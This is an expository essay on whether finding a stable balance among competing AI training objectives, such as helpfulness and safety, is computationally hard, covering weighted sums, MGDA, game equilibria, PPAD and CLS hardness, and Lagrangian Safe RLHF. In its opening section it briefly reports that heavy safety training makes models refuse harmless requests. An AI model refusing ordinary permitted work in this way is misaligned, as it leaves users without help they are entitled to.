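# Is Finding a Stable Balance Among Competing Training Objectives Computationally Hard?

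## Balance, fixed points and what "hard" means

Developers train an AI system towards several conflicting aims at once. They want a chatbot to answer questions fully, refuse dangerous requests and tell the truth. A stable balance among these aims is a setting of the system that further training would not change. Whether any method can find such a setting quickly is a question for complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. The answer depends heavily on what "balance" means, and people who train models use the idea in at least three ways.

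When a language model is trained for both helpfulness and safety, heavy safety training tends to make it refuse harmless requests, and heavy helpfulness training tends to weaken its safeguards (*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, 2025). *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) compared many training configurations of models that act through tools, and found safety and helpfulness negatively correlated throughout, with a straight line accounting for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). Training on both aims together only moved the model to another point on the same line. Yet some models that supplied the training data scored well on both with a fairly simple approach, which was to gather information with their tools and then offer the user clear options instead of acting. So better settings probably existed and training missed them.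 Too little data or a poor method could explain that just as well as computational hardness could.

Helpfulness and harmlessness are also not simple opposites. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) studied reward models, which are networks that score a chatbot's responses during training. A reward model trained on both aims often did much worse than models trained on only one. But the model trained only on harmlessness beat the one trained only on helpfulness on adversarial tests of helpfulness, such as factual accuracy and precise instruction-following.

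### Three meanings of one balance

The simplest reading adds the two scores up. A developer picks a weight α between 0 and 1, and training raises

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{helpful}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{safety}}.$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.6 to 0.8 as the typical range for the weight α. Changing the weight visibly changes the model's behaviour. In an example from *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), a user asks for an explicit sex scene. With a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness, the model refuses flatly; with equal weights, it still declines but offers to write a romantic scene. On a harmless request for advice, the model gives much the same answer at both settings, but in a different tone.

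A developer can instead set a floor τ under safety and ask for as much helpfulness as the floor allows:

$$\text{maximise } H(\theta) \quad \text{while keeping} \quad S(\theta) \ge \tau.$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and H and S are its helpfulness and safety scores, averaged over prompts and responses. *BSO* (2026) calls this constrained form the dominant approach. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* treats the weighted sum as the constrained form's practical implementation, which is convenient but slightly imprecise, because a large enough gain in helpfulness can offset any loss of safety under a weighted sum, while a floor rules out any loss that takes safety below it.

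In the remaining reading, each objective belongs to a separate player. Suppose one network drafts responses and is scored on helpfulness, while another edits the drafts and is scored on safety. The pair is in balance when neither network could raise its own score by changing while the other stays the same. Training does not maximize a combined score, and nobody has chosen how to weigh helpfulness against safety. Generative adversarial networks have a broadly similar setup, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones.

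### Gradients, fixed points and players

An *objective* is a number computed from a model's behaviour that training tries to raise; a *loss* is one that training tries to lower. For a language model the behaviour in question is its *policy*, the probabilities with which it gives each possible response. The *gradient* of a function f, written ∇f, lists its slope with respect to each parameter and so points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent takes repeated small steps the other way:

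$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \eta \nabla f(x_k),$$

where η is the step size. If the parameters must stay within limits, the method pulls any step that overshoots back to the nearest permitted point.

A *stationary point* is a setting from which no small permitted change improves the objective to first order. Away from the limits on the settings, the gradient there is zero. A stationary point may be a local minimum, but it may also be a saddle or a peak. A *fixed point* of an update rule is one that the rule maps to itself, and the fixed points of gradient descent are exactly the stationary points of f. Computers work to finite precision, so the realistic aim is an *approximate fixed point*, which the update moves by at most a tolerance ε.

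With several players, the corresponding idea is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices, one per player, in which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The players may need to randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium has both players picking each option a third of the time. One equilibrium can also be worse for every player than another. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) gives the example of the stag hunt, where two hunters get 8 each if both hunt the stag, a hunter who goes for a hare gets 1 regardless, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, but so is both hunting hares, at an eighth of the payoff, because neither hunter gains by switching alone. Similarly, a stable balance between helpfulness and safety could be bad for both.

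When the players are neural networks, a full Nash equilibrium may not exist. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses a *local* Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by slightly changing its own parameters. Complexity theorists usually relax this further, requiring only that no player can gain to first order. The equilibrium is then a fixed point of the update rule in which all players take gradient steps simultaneously.

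### Is there one function to descend?

A weighted sum gives training a single function to improve, and every sufficiently small gradient step improves it until the gradient vanishes. With several players such a function may or may not exist, and there is an exact test. Let player 1 control x and lower a loss ℓ₁, and let player 2 control y and lower a loss ℓ₂. Put each player's own slope into one list, the update field, and differentiate each entry with respect to both variables:

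$$\xi = \left(\frac{\partial \ell_1}{\partial x},\ \frac{\partial \ell_2}{\partial y}\right), \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix} \dfrac{\partial^2 \ell_1}{\partial x^2} & \dfrac{\partial^2 \ell_1}{\partial y\,\partial x} \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial^2 \ell_2}{\partial x\,\partial y} & \dfrac{\partial^2 \ell_2}{\partial y^2} \end{pmatrix}.$$

The field ξ is the gradient of a single function φ only if J is symmetric everywhere, meaning that its two off-diagonal entries are always equal. This is because both entries would be mixed second derivatives of φ, and the order of differentiation doesn't matter. The converse also holds if the domain has no holes. When such a φ exists, game theorists call the game a *potential game* and φ its potential. *Generalized potential games* (2019) also counts a game as a (weighted) potential game if multiplying each player's loss by a suitable positive constant makes J symmetric.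 Letcher and colleagues point out that in general there is no reason to expect ξ to be the gradient of a single function.

The simplest example of this failure is f(x, y) = xy, with x descending and y ascending. Raising xy is the same as lowering −xy, so the two losses are xy and −xy. Their field is (y, −x), and the off-diagonal entries of its Jacobian are 1 and −1. Multiplying the losses by positive constants cannot make these entries equal. The only balance is the origin, where both slopes are zero.

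Start at (1, 0) with step size 0.1. The first step leads to (1, 0.1), the next to (0.99, 0.2), the one after to (0.97, 0.299). The pair is turning around the origin and drifting outwards. One line of algebra, which *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) sets out, shows why:

$$(x-\eta y)^2 + (y+\eta x)^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

The cross terms cancel, and each step multiplies the distance from the balance by √1.01. After 100 steps the distance is about 1.64, and the pair has circled the balance a little more than one and a half times. Smaller steps slow the drift but don't stop it. After 1,000 steps of size 0.01, the distance is about 1.05. In the limit of infinitely small steps, x² + y² never changes and the path is a circle. If the players take turns instead of moving at the same time, the distance stays bounded but still doesn't shrink to zero.

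The balance of xy is easy to find by inspection, since it is the origin, and slightly different rules reach it. One of them, extrapolation, takes a trial step and then moves from the original point using the slopes found at the trial point. With step size 0.1, each step multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 0.9901, so after 100 steps the distance is about 0.61 of its starting value. Shugart and Altschuler (2025) show in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* that the original rule, *gradient descent-ascent*, also converges if each player steps backwards at alternate moves. They prove that it fails on this problem if the step sizes are constant, always non-negative, or always equal for the two players.

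So a method can fail on an easy problem, and failing the symmetry test removes a guarantee but doesn't prove that the problem is hard. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction using linear programming, the optimisation of a linear function under linear constraints. The simplex method can take an enormous number of steps on a linear program, but other methods solve linear programs efficiently. Proving that a problem is hard requires an argument that covers every possible method.

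### Why NP-hardness is the wrong notion

Such arguments usually show that a problem is NP-hard. P is the class of problems that some method solves in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, whether or not they are easy to find. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield fast methods for every problem in NP. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true.

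Some formulas have no satisfying assignment, but a balance often has to exist. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that every continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself has a fixed point. Two players whose parameters are confined to fixed ranges give an example. One steps downhill on a smooth function, the other steps uphill, and any parameter that overshoots is brought back into range. The combined update is such a map, so it has a fixed point, and any difficulty must lie in finding it.

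Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou showed that problems like this are very unlikely to be NP-hard. Goldberg gives the argument for Nash equilibria. Suppose we could translate any formula into a game and tell from any equilibrium of that game whether the formula was satisfiable. The game for any unsatisfiable formula would still have an equilibrium, which would be a short, checkable proof that no assignment satisfies the formula. This would mean that NP = co-NP, which complexity theorists consider almost as unlikely as P = NP.

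The problem can become NP-hard when a solution is no longer guaranteed to exist or must meet extra requirements. Fearnley and colleagues note that it is NP-hard to decide whether a function on an unbounded domain has any stationary point. Finding an equilibrium that gives a player at least a stated payoff is also NP-hard. If the training objectives are treated as players in a game, a developer who wants an equilibrium with a minimum safety score faces this second kind of problem.

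### Following a line to its end

In *On the Complexity of the Parity Argument*, Papadimitriou (1994) proposed sorting problems with a guaranteed solution by the reason the solution exists. The most important reason here is that a directed path with a start must have an end. The corresponding search problem is End-of-the-Line.

Fearnley and colleagues illustrate the problem with eight vertices, each with at most one arrow in and one arrow out. Vertex 1 is a known start. Arrows that fit their description include 1→4→2→8 and 7→6→3, with vertex 5 on its own. The task is to name any end of a path, or any start other than vertex 1. Following the arrows from 1 leads to 8, which is a correct answer. Vertices 3 and 7 are also correct, though the path from 1 doesn't reach them. An answer must exist because every arrow has one head and one tail, so there are exactly as many ends as starts.

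With eight vertices this is trivial. The real problem has 2ⁿ vertices, and instead of listing them, the input gives two small circuits that compute the next and previous vertex for any given vertex. For n = 100, a path could have about 10³⁰ steps, which would take some 40 trillion years to follow at a billion steps a second. A fast method would have to use the circuits to find the answer without following the whole path, and nobody knows one that works in general.

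Approximate fixed points lead to the same kind of walk. In two dimensions, we cut the domain into tiny triangles and colour each corner 0, 1 or 2 according to the rough direction in which the update pushes it. If a triangle has all three colours, its corners are pushed three different ways, and since the update is continuous, it can barely move the points inside. To find such a triangle, we enter the domain through an outer edge with colours 0 and 1 (a standard construction ensures that there is only one). If the third corner has colour 2, we stop. Otherwise the triangle has exactly one other 0–1 edge, so we cross that edge and repeat. The walk can't leave the domain or rejoin its own track, so it must stop in a three-coloured triangle. The triangles are the vertices of an End-of-the-Line graph and the crossings are its arrows.

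*Reductions* connect such problems. Problem A reduces to problem B if one fast procedure turns every instance of A into an instance of B, and another turns any solution of that B instance back into a solution of the original. A fast method for B then gives a fast method for A. *PPAD*, short for "polynomial parity argument on a directed graph", is the class of search problems that reduce to End-of-the-Line. A problem is *PPAD-hard* if End-of-the-Line reduces to it, and *PPAD-complete* if it is also in PPAD. Papadimitriou proved that finding Brouwer fixed points is PPAD-complete, and later work proved the same for finding Nash equilibria. No PPAD-hard problem has a polynomial-time method unless PPAD = P, which nobody has proved or ruled out.

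Other solutions exist because a process that keeps lowering a value over finitely many options must stop. The class *PLS* ("polynomial local search") is based on this principle. An instance gives a value for each option and a rule that suggests a next option, and the task is to find an option whose suggested successor does not have a lower value.

Gradient descent fits both principles because it searches for a fixed point and lowers a function's value as it goes. *CLS*, for "continuous local search", was originally defined as a class for such problems, and Fearnley and colleagues proved that it equals the overlap of PPAD and PLS. They also proved that finding a point where gradient descent stops, to very high precision, is as hard as any problem in CLS, even with only two variables. They think the overlap is hard because, if every problem in it could be solved quickly, then given one instance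 of a PPAD-complete problem and one of a PLS-complete problem, we could always quickly solve at least one of them.

*CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the line problem that makes the link to the symmetry test easy to see. Each vertex carries a number, called a milestone, that rises along every arrow. End-of-the-Line captures exactly CLS with milestones and PPAD without them. A potential function supplies the milestones. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) accordingly describes gradient descent-ascent as a pure fixed-point problem with no potential function.

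### How precise, and with what access

A hardness claim also depends on how the number of steps grows as ε shrinks. If ε is one in a million, 1/ε is a million, but log₂(1/ε) is only about 20. An algorithm whose number of steps is polynomial in log(1/ε) needs modestly more steps for each further digit of precision, while one whose number of steps is proportional to 1/ε needs ten times as many.

Gradient descent on a single function takes a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε, in any number of dimensions. To prove this, suppose the slope of f changes at a rate of at most L, and set the step size to 1/L. Each step that moves the point by more than ε then lowers f by more than Lε²/2. If f can fall by at most B, there are at most 2B/(Lε²) such steps. The CLS-hardness of gradient descent therefore applies only when ε is exponentially small, which makes 1/ε exponentially large. Training runs do not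 need dozens of exact digits, so for a single objective this hardness is mostly of theoretical interest.

That argument needs a function that decreases at every step, and descent-ascent doesn't have one. Bernasconi and Castiglioni prove that no method can find approximate fixed points of descent-ascent in time polynomial in 1/ε and the rest of the input unless PPAD = P. Their result is a much more serious obstacle because it applies at tolerances where minimising a single function is easy.

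Hardness also depends on how a method can access the function. In the *white-box* setting, a method receives a full description of the function, such as a circuit or a program, and can analyse it in any way. PPAD-hardness and CLS-hardness apply to this setting and rest on the unproved belief that these classes contain hard problems. In the *black-box* setting, a method can only query the function's value and gradient at chosen points. Proofs that every such method needs many queries do not rely on an unproved belief, but they leave open whether reading the description would help. Developers have the full description of their networks, but gradient-based training uses little beyond values and gradients, so both kinds of result are relevant to training.

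Kalavasis and colleagues prove both a query lower bound and a computational hardness result for the smallest possible contest, in which each player controls a single number between 0 and 1. With query access, every deterministic method needs at least on the order of 1/√ε queries in the worst case, so making ε a million times smaller raises this minimum about a thousandfold. With the full description, the problem is CLS-hard, so a method with running time polynomial in log(1/ε) would put all of CLS in P.

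## Weighted sums and compromise gradients in a single model

Most multi-objective training uses a weighted sum. For any number of losses that share one set of parameters θ, the sum is

$$f_\lambda(\theta) = \sum_i \lambda_i f_i(\theta), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1.$$

*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains a separate language model for each setting of the weights, so that people who care more about harmlessness can pick a different model from those who care more about helpfulness.

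A setting of the parameters is *Pareto-optimal* if no other setting improves one loss without worsening another. It is *weakly* Pareto-optimal if no other setting improves every loss at once. Both definitions compare θ with every other possible setting, which gradient methods can't do, so the theory falls back on a local condition. A setting is *Pareto-stationary* if no small change improves every loss at once to first order. Sampaio (2025), in *Complexity Bounds for Smooth Multiobjective Optimization*, measures how far a setting is from this condition by the length of the shortest weighted average of the gradients:

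$$\mathcal{G}(\theta) = \min_{\lambda} \Big\| \sum_i \lambda_i \nabla f_i(\theta) \Big\|.$$

The gap is zero exactly at the Pareto-stationary settings. If some weighted average of the gradients is zero, no step v lowers every loss to first order, because every product ∇fᵢ·v would have to be negative, while the same weighted average of those products is zero. If no weighted average is zero, a small step in the direction opposite the shortest one lowers every loss.

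### A step that lowers every loss

The second half of that argument is also an algorithm, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri proposed around 2009. Ozan Sener and Vladlen Koltun applied it to neural networks with several tasks in 2018. At each step, MGDA finds the averaging weights that make the averaged gradient d as short as possible, then moves the parameters against d. *MGDA-DECOUPLED* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) describes the same step as the direction, among all those of a given length, whose smallest improvement across the losses is largest.

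For two gradients g₁ and g₂ at an obtuse angle, the weight on the first is

$$\lambda_1 = \frac{\|g_2\|^2 - g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1 - g_2\|^2}.$$

If g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.5, 1), their dot product is −0.5, so a small step against either gradient alone would raise the other loss. The formula gives λ₁ = 1.75/3.25 ≈ 0.538, which leaves a weight of 0.462 for the second loss, and the weighted average is d ≈ (0.308, 0.462). The dot products g₁·d and g₂·d are both about 0.308, so a step of −0.1d lowers each loss by about 0.031, to first order.

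Fixed weights might have done nearly as well here. Any λ₁ between 1/3 and 5/7 lowers both losses at this point. Equal weights lower the first loss at a rate of 0.25 and the second at 0.375. But fixing λ₁ at 0.2 would raise the first loss.

### Why this balance is easy to find

For any fixed weights, ordinary gradient descent on the weighted sum takes on the order of 1/ε² steps to reach a point where the sum's gradient is shorter than ε, as it does for any single function. The gap 𝒢 is also below ε at that point, because it is a minimum over all weights, including the fixed ones. So finding an approximately Pareto-stationary setting, unlike finding a fixed point of descent-ascent, cannot be PPAD-hard at moderate precision unless PPAD = P.

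MGDA gets a similar bound, though its weights change from point to point and its update need not be the gradient of any single function. The shortest average d satisfies gᵢ·d ≥ ‖d‖² for every loss. If each gradient again changes at a rate of at most L, a step of size 1/L therefore lowers every loss by at least ‖d‖²/(2L). If at least one loss can fall by at most B in total, the method takes at most 2BL/ε² steps before ‖d‖ drops below ε. Sampaio proves a matching lower bound of order 1/ε² for first-order methods on non-convex losses, so no choice of weights can improve the worst-case rate.

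Fearnley and colleagues proved that the single-loss problem at very high precision is CLS-complete when the parameters must stay within a bounded region. Hollender and Zampetakis (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Non-Convex Optimization*, show that without this limit it is PLS-complete, even with two parameters. They were surprised that removing constraints makes the problem harder. One explanation is that Brouwer's theorem needs a bounded set, so only the descent argument guarantees a solution on an unbounded domain. With two parameters, the unbounded problem also takes more queries, on the order of 1/ε compared with 1/√ε for the bounded one.

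Both classifications should carry over to several losses. The problem is at least as hard as with one loss, because when all the losses are identical, a Pareto-stationary setting is just a stationary point of that loss. It is also no harder, because any stationary point of the first loss alone is already Pareto-stationary.

### What the guarantee leaves out

That last observation is a reason to doubt that Pareto stationarity amounts to balance. A model trained on helpfulness alone until its gradient vanishes is Pareto-stationary for helpfulness and safety, with a weight of 1 on helpfulness and 0 on safety. Pareto-stationary points are computationally easy to find partly because the definition is so weak.

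Vári-Kakas and colleagues give an example in which MGDA itself stops too early. Their two losses are

$$f_1 = \theta_1^2 + (\theta_2 - 1)^2, \qquad f_2 = 20\big[e^{(\|\theta\|^2 - 1)^2} - 1\big].$$

Both losses are zero at (0, 1), so there is no real conflict. But f₂ is zero everywhere on the unit circle, and its gradient vanishes there. When MGDA reaches the circle, it puts nearly all its weight on f₂, which is already zero, and stalls. Every point on the circle is weakly Pareto-optimal because f₂ can't be improved further. An equal-weight sum reaches (0, 1) in 1,201 steps. MGDA-Decoupled, the variant that Vári-Kakas and colleagues propose, divides each gradient by its current loss before computing the weights and reaches (0, 1) in 265 steps.

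Sampaio shows that Pareto stationarity and weak Pareto optimality are equivalent when the losses are convex, which makes the guarantee stronger. Neural network losses aren't convex, and *STIMULUS* (2025) notes that finding a Pareto-optimal setting is NP-hard in general.

Weighted sums also miss some good trade-offs. Suppose the only available models score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on helpfulness and safety. The third is Pareto-optimal, because neither of the others beats it on both counts. Yet with weights that sum to 1, its weighted score is always 0.4, while at least one of the other two scores 0.5 or more. On a smooth trade-off curve that bends inwards, such a point is still a stationary point of some weighted sum of the losses, which is how *Pareto Navigation Gradient Descent* (2021) defines Pareto stationarity. But it isn't a minimum of that sum, so descent with fixed weights tends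 to move towards one end of the curve. MGDA can stop there because it adjusts its weights as it runs.

It is unclear how much this limitation matters for language models in practice. A system that chose between the two extreme models by coin toss would average (0.5, 0.5), which beats the model that weighted sums can't find. Language models already sample their responses, so a flexible enough model could reproduce the coin toss.

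Choosing a particular point on the curve is harder than reaching the curve. *ParetoM3* (Tang and Lu, 2026) lets the developer supply a preference function and minimises it over the Pareto-optimal settings, a problem that is NP-hard in general. Its algorithm relaxes Pareto optimality to weak Pareto optimality and adds a penalty for any improvement that all the losses could still share. It reaches an approximate solution in a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε, but only if every weighted loss is close to its global minimum wherever it is nearly flat. This assumption rules out the bad stationary points that make the general problem hard, but it is not known whether it holds for a large language model.

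Sometimes two objectives can both improve whatever their weights. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models on helpfulness and one other objective at several weights. In the human-rated HelpSteer data, helpfulness and correctness favored different responses in under 3% of response pairs, and both scores rose at every weight. Helpfulness and brevity favored different responses in 77% of pairs, and no weight improved both. In the AI-rated UltraFeedback data, objectives looked compatible before training, yet no weight improved both. Long, repetitive responses account for much of that failure, since both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15 when the same models generated text with repetition control.

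### Nash bargaining is a different idea

Nash-MTL, a popular weighting method that Aviv Navon and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses John Nash's bargaining solution, not Nash equilibrium. The bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. In Nash-MTL, the parties are the losses, the deal is a shared update of limited length, and no deal means no update.

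For the two gradients above, bargaining maximises the product of the two improvements, which gives weights of about 0.528 and 0.472, close to MGDA's. The first loss then falls at a rate of 0.292 and the second at 0.326, so the improvements are no longer equal, but their product is larger than under MGDA. The logarithm of the product is concave, so standard methods can maximise it efficiently.

None of this is an equilibrium computation, because the losses all share θ and none has a separate variable that could be changed independently. Hardness results for Nash equilibria therefore don't apply to Nash-MTL.

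### Weights that must obey a rule

So far, any weights that cancel the gradients would do. Suppose instead that a rule w(θ) prescribes the weights at every setting, and the balance must satisfy

$$\sum_i w_i(\theta)\, \nabla f_i(\theta) = 0.$$

If the weighting rule is continuous and the parameters stay within fixed ranges, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the corresponding update has a fixed point. Finding one can be as hard as finding a Brouwer fixed point in general. This hardness claim is an inference, since no published theorem appears to cover weighting rules specifically, but the construction is short.

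Let g be any continuous map from the cube [0,1]ⁿ to itself. For each parameter θⱼ, take two trivial losses, θⱼ and −θⱼ, with weights

$$w_j^{\pm}(\theta) = \frac{1 \pm (\theta_j - g_j(\theta))}{2n}.$$

These weights are never negative and they add up to 1. The weighted gradient is (θ − g(θ))/n, which is zero exactly where g(θ) = θ. Let g be the descent-ascent update from Bernasconi and Castiglioni's theorem. A method that quickly found balances under arbitrary rules, even at moderate precision, would then find approximate fixed points of descent-ascent just as quickly, so the problem is PPAD-hard. Every setting in this example is Pareto-stationary, because lowering θⱼ always raises −θⱼ, so the difficulty comes entirely from the rule.

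Nobody would train with that rule, and some sensible rules are harmless. If each weight is proportional to the exponential of its loss, the weighted gradient is the gradient of log Σ exp(fᵢ), and ordinary gradient descent works. MGDA's rule is also safe, because every loss falls. A rule's safety depends on whether some quantity keeps improving under it. There may be no such quantity when training itself adjusts the weights, as with a learned penalty on unsafe behaviour.

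Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use an adaptive rule of this kind in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. The rule raises an objective's weight when that objective's gradient is large and points the same way as the others. They write that the weights converge to a "multi-objective equilibrium", but their theorem shows only that the ratio between any two weights stays bounded. The theorem also assumes that step sizes shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, which would make the weights settle whether or not they had reached a balance.

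### Experiments on language models

Dynamic weighting did fairly well in practice. Lu, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on mathematics problems for accuracy, brevity and clarity. With the reinforcement-learning method GRPO, the dynamic rule matched the best fixed weights on accuracy (0.836) while cutting the average response from 831 tokens to 650 and raising clarity from 0.948 to 0.980. With a second method, REINFORCE, it improved all three measures. With RLOO, it produced shorter and clearer answers than the best fixed weights, but slightly less accurate ones (0.820 against 0.830). The weight on brevity soon fell to about 0.2, probably because brevity is easy to learn and needed little further training.

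The evidence for PAMA is much weaker. MGDA needs a separate gradient for each objective, which takes a lot of computation with billions of parameters. He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, avoid this by minimising an upper bound on the length of the averaged gradient. The bound depends only on each objective's *advantage*, which is how much better a response scored than expected. Weights that minimise the bound need not minimise the gradient itself, so MGDA's argument that every loss falls doesn't automatically apply. He and Maghsudi claim convergence to a Pareto-stationary point. They describe this as a point where no objective can improve without another getting worse, but that describes Pareto optimality, which their theorem doesn't establish.

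In He and Maghsudi's own tests, on models from 125 million to 7 billion parameters, PAMA's training curves ended above those of a fixed weighted sum and an approximate form of MGDA. When Lu, Wang and colleagues reimplemented PAMA for their mathematics task, it reached an accuracy of only 0.360, with responses averaging 1,936 tokens, while fixed weights reached at least 0.830. He and Maghsudi's code was not public, so the reimplementation may be at fault. The difference in tasks could also matter, since all three of the original tests rewarded long responses and the new one rewarded short ones.

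MGDA-Decoupled brought small gains. Vári-Kakas and colleagues fine-tuned two small models for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, then had GPT-4o compare their responses with the best-rated ones in the dataset. On the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model, the method raised the net win rate (wins minus losses) by 2.3 percentage points over the starting model, and no other method's gain was statistically significant. On helpfulness alone, it won 56.5% of comparisons, and equal weights won 56.3%. The four objectives overlap considerably, so this was not a hard test of how the method handles conflict.

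Lu and Jiang (2026) report less encouraging results from the broadest comparison, in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*. They tested nine weighting methods, including fixed weights, MGDA, Nash-MTL and PAMA, alongside one of their own. They counted a run as suffering interference if one objective fell well below its peak while another improved. On mathematics problems, this happened in 19 of 30 runs, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. To check whether unstable training alone could explain the drop, they also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on accuracy alone. Its final accuracy was 0.535, compared with 0.359 when it trained on all three objectives with a fixed weighted sum.

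Their explanation starts from how reinforcement learning shifts probability towards responses with a high combined score. To first order, an objective improves if its own score tends to be high on those responses, and declines if that score tends to be low. An easy objective such as brevity can dominate the combined score and make a harder one decline. This explanation predicts single steps better than whole runs, and Lu and Jiang report that it fails to explain the fall in mathematics accuracy.

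On that model, MGDA's accuracy fell 0.42 from its peak, the largest drop of any method. The theory guarantees improvement only for exact gradients and small enough steps, and these runs estimated gradients from sampled responses, so the result doesn't contradict it. Lu and Jiang's own method increases an objective's weight when its link to the combined score weakens. It raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435, but by then accuracy had 74% of the total weight and brevity had worsened, so some of the gain may come from choosing a different trade-off.

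Interference also depended heavily on the model. Eighteen of the 19 affected runs were on one of two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B, with the same objectives and training procedure, eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives at once. Worst-case hardness can't explain that difference, since the formal problem is the same for all three models. Lu and Jiang suggest that interference depends partly on how much probability a model already assigns to the best response, because when that probability is small, training can stall near solutions that favour the easy objectives.

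## Safety as a constraint with an adjustable penalty

A penalty on unsafe behaviour that adjusts itself during training is a changing weight, so the arguments showing that fixed weights and MGDA are easy don't automatically apply to it. The best-known example comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to write responses that a reward model scores highly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a cost model, a second network whose score is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. Training then raises the average reward while trying to keep the average cost below a cap.

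Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as a ban on every harmful response, but this was hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the average cost instead. This is weaker, since nine responses with a cost of −1 offset one with a cost of 9. Some later methods are stricter. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF requires a safety guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

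### The penalty and its two update rules

Let J_R(θ) be the average reward and J_C(θ) the amount by which the average cost exceeds the cap, which is negative for a model under the cap. Safe RLHF tries to solve

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big].$$

The expression in brackets is the *Lagrangian*, and λ is its *multiplier*. If the model exceeds the cap, raising λ increases the expression without limit, so no such model can be a solution. If the model is under the cap, the best λ is zero and only the reward term remains. The min-max problem therefore has the same solutions as the constrained one.

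Training alternates between two updates:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \frac{\eta}{1+\lambda_k}\,\nabla_\theta\big[-J_R(\theta_k) + \lambda_k J_C(\theta_k)\big],$$

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C(\theta_k).$$

In practice, the model's update also has a term that preserves what it learned from supervised examples. The first rule is gradient descent on a weighted sum, with weights 1/(1+λ) on reward and λ/(1+λ) on cost. The second raises λ while the cost exceeds the cap and lowers it otherwise. With λ = 1, α = 0.04 and an excess cost of 2, one step raises λ by about 8%. The logarithm keeps λ positive but makes a small λ slow to recover. At λ = 0.01, the same excess raises it by only 0.08%. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same multiplier rule to models that take images as well as text as input.

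Dai and colleagues put the language model Alpaca-7B through three rounds of this training. Human raters flagged 53.08% of the original model's responses as harmful, and 2.45% of the final model's. In head-to-head comparisons by humans, the model's Elo rating (the system used in chess) rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. These gains can't all be due to the multiplier, because each round also used new preference data, and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke unsafe answers. A more direct test compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights achieved one aim at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged the results worse than those of Safe RLHF.

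### A game with an easy second player

Lagrangian training looks like a two-player game because the model lowers the Lagrangian and the multiplier raises it. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes such training as finding a Nash equilibrium, though its second player is a target distribution. The game also fails the symmetry test. With a single parameter θ, the off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian are J_C′(θ) and −J_C′(θ), which are equal only where the derivative of the cost is zero.

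But the second player's problem is trivial, because the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ. If λ must stay between 0 and some limit Λ, its best value is 0 for a model under the cap and Λ for a model over it. Substituting that choice gives

$$\Phi(\theta) = -J_R(\theta) + \Lambda \max\big(0,\ J_C(\theta)\big).$$

Training can therefore lower a single function, which adds a fixed penalty for each unit of cost above the cap. The function's only difficulty is a kink where the cost equals the cap. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) similarly replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty.

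Optimisation researchers call such problems *nonconvex-concave* because the first player's problem may have any shape, but the second player's is concave, and a straight line counts as concave. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) note in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* that methods can find approximate local solutions to these problems with a number of queries polynomial in 1/ε and the number of parameters. This requires product constraints, since even nonconvex-concave problems can be hard under joint constraints. A multiplier with a fixed range meets this requirement, so finding such a balance cannot be PPAD-hard at moderate precision unless PPAD = P.

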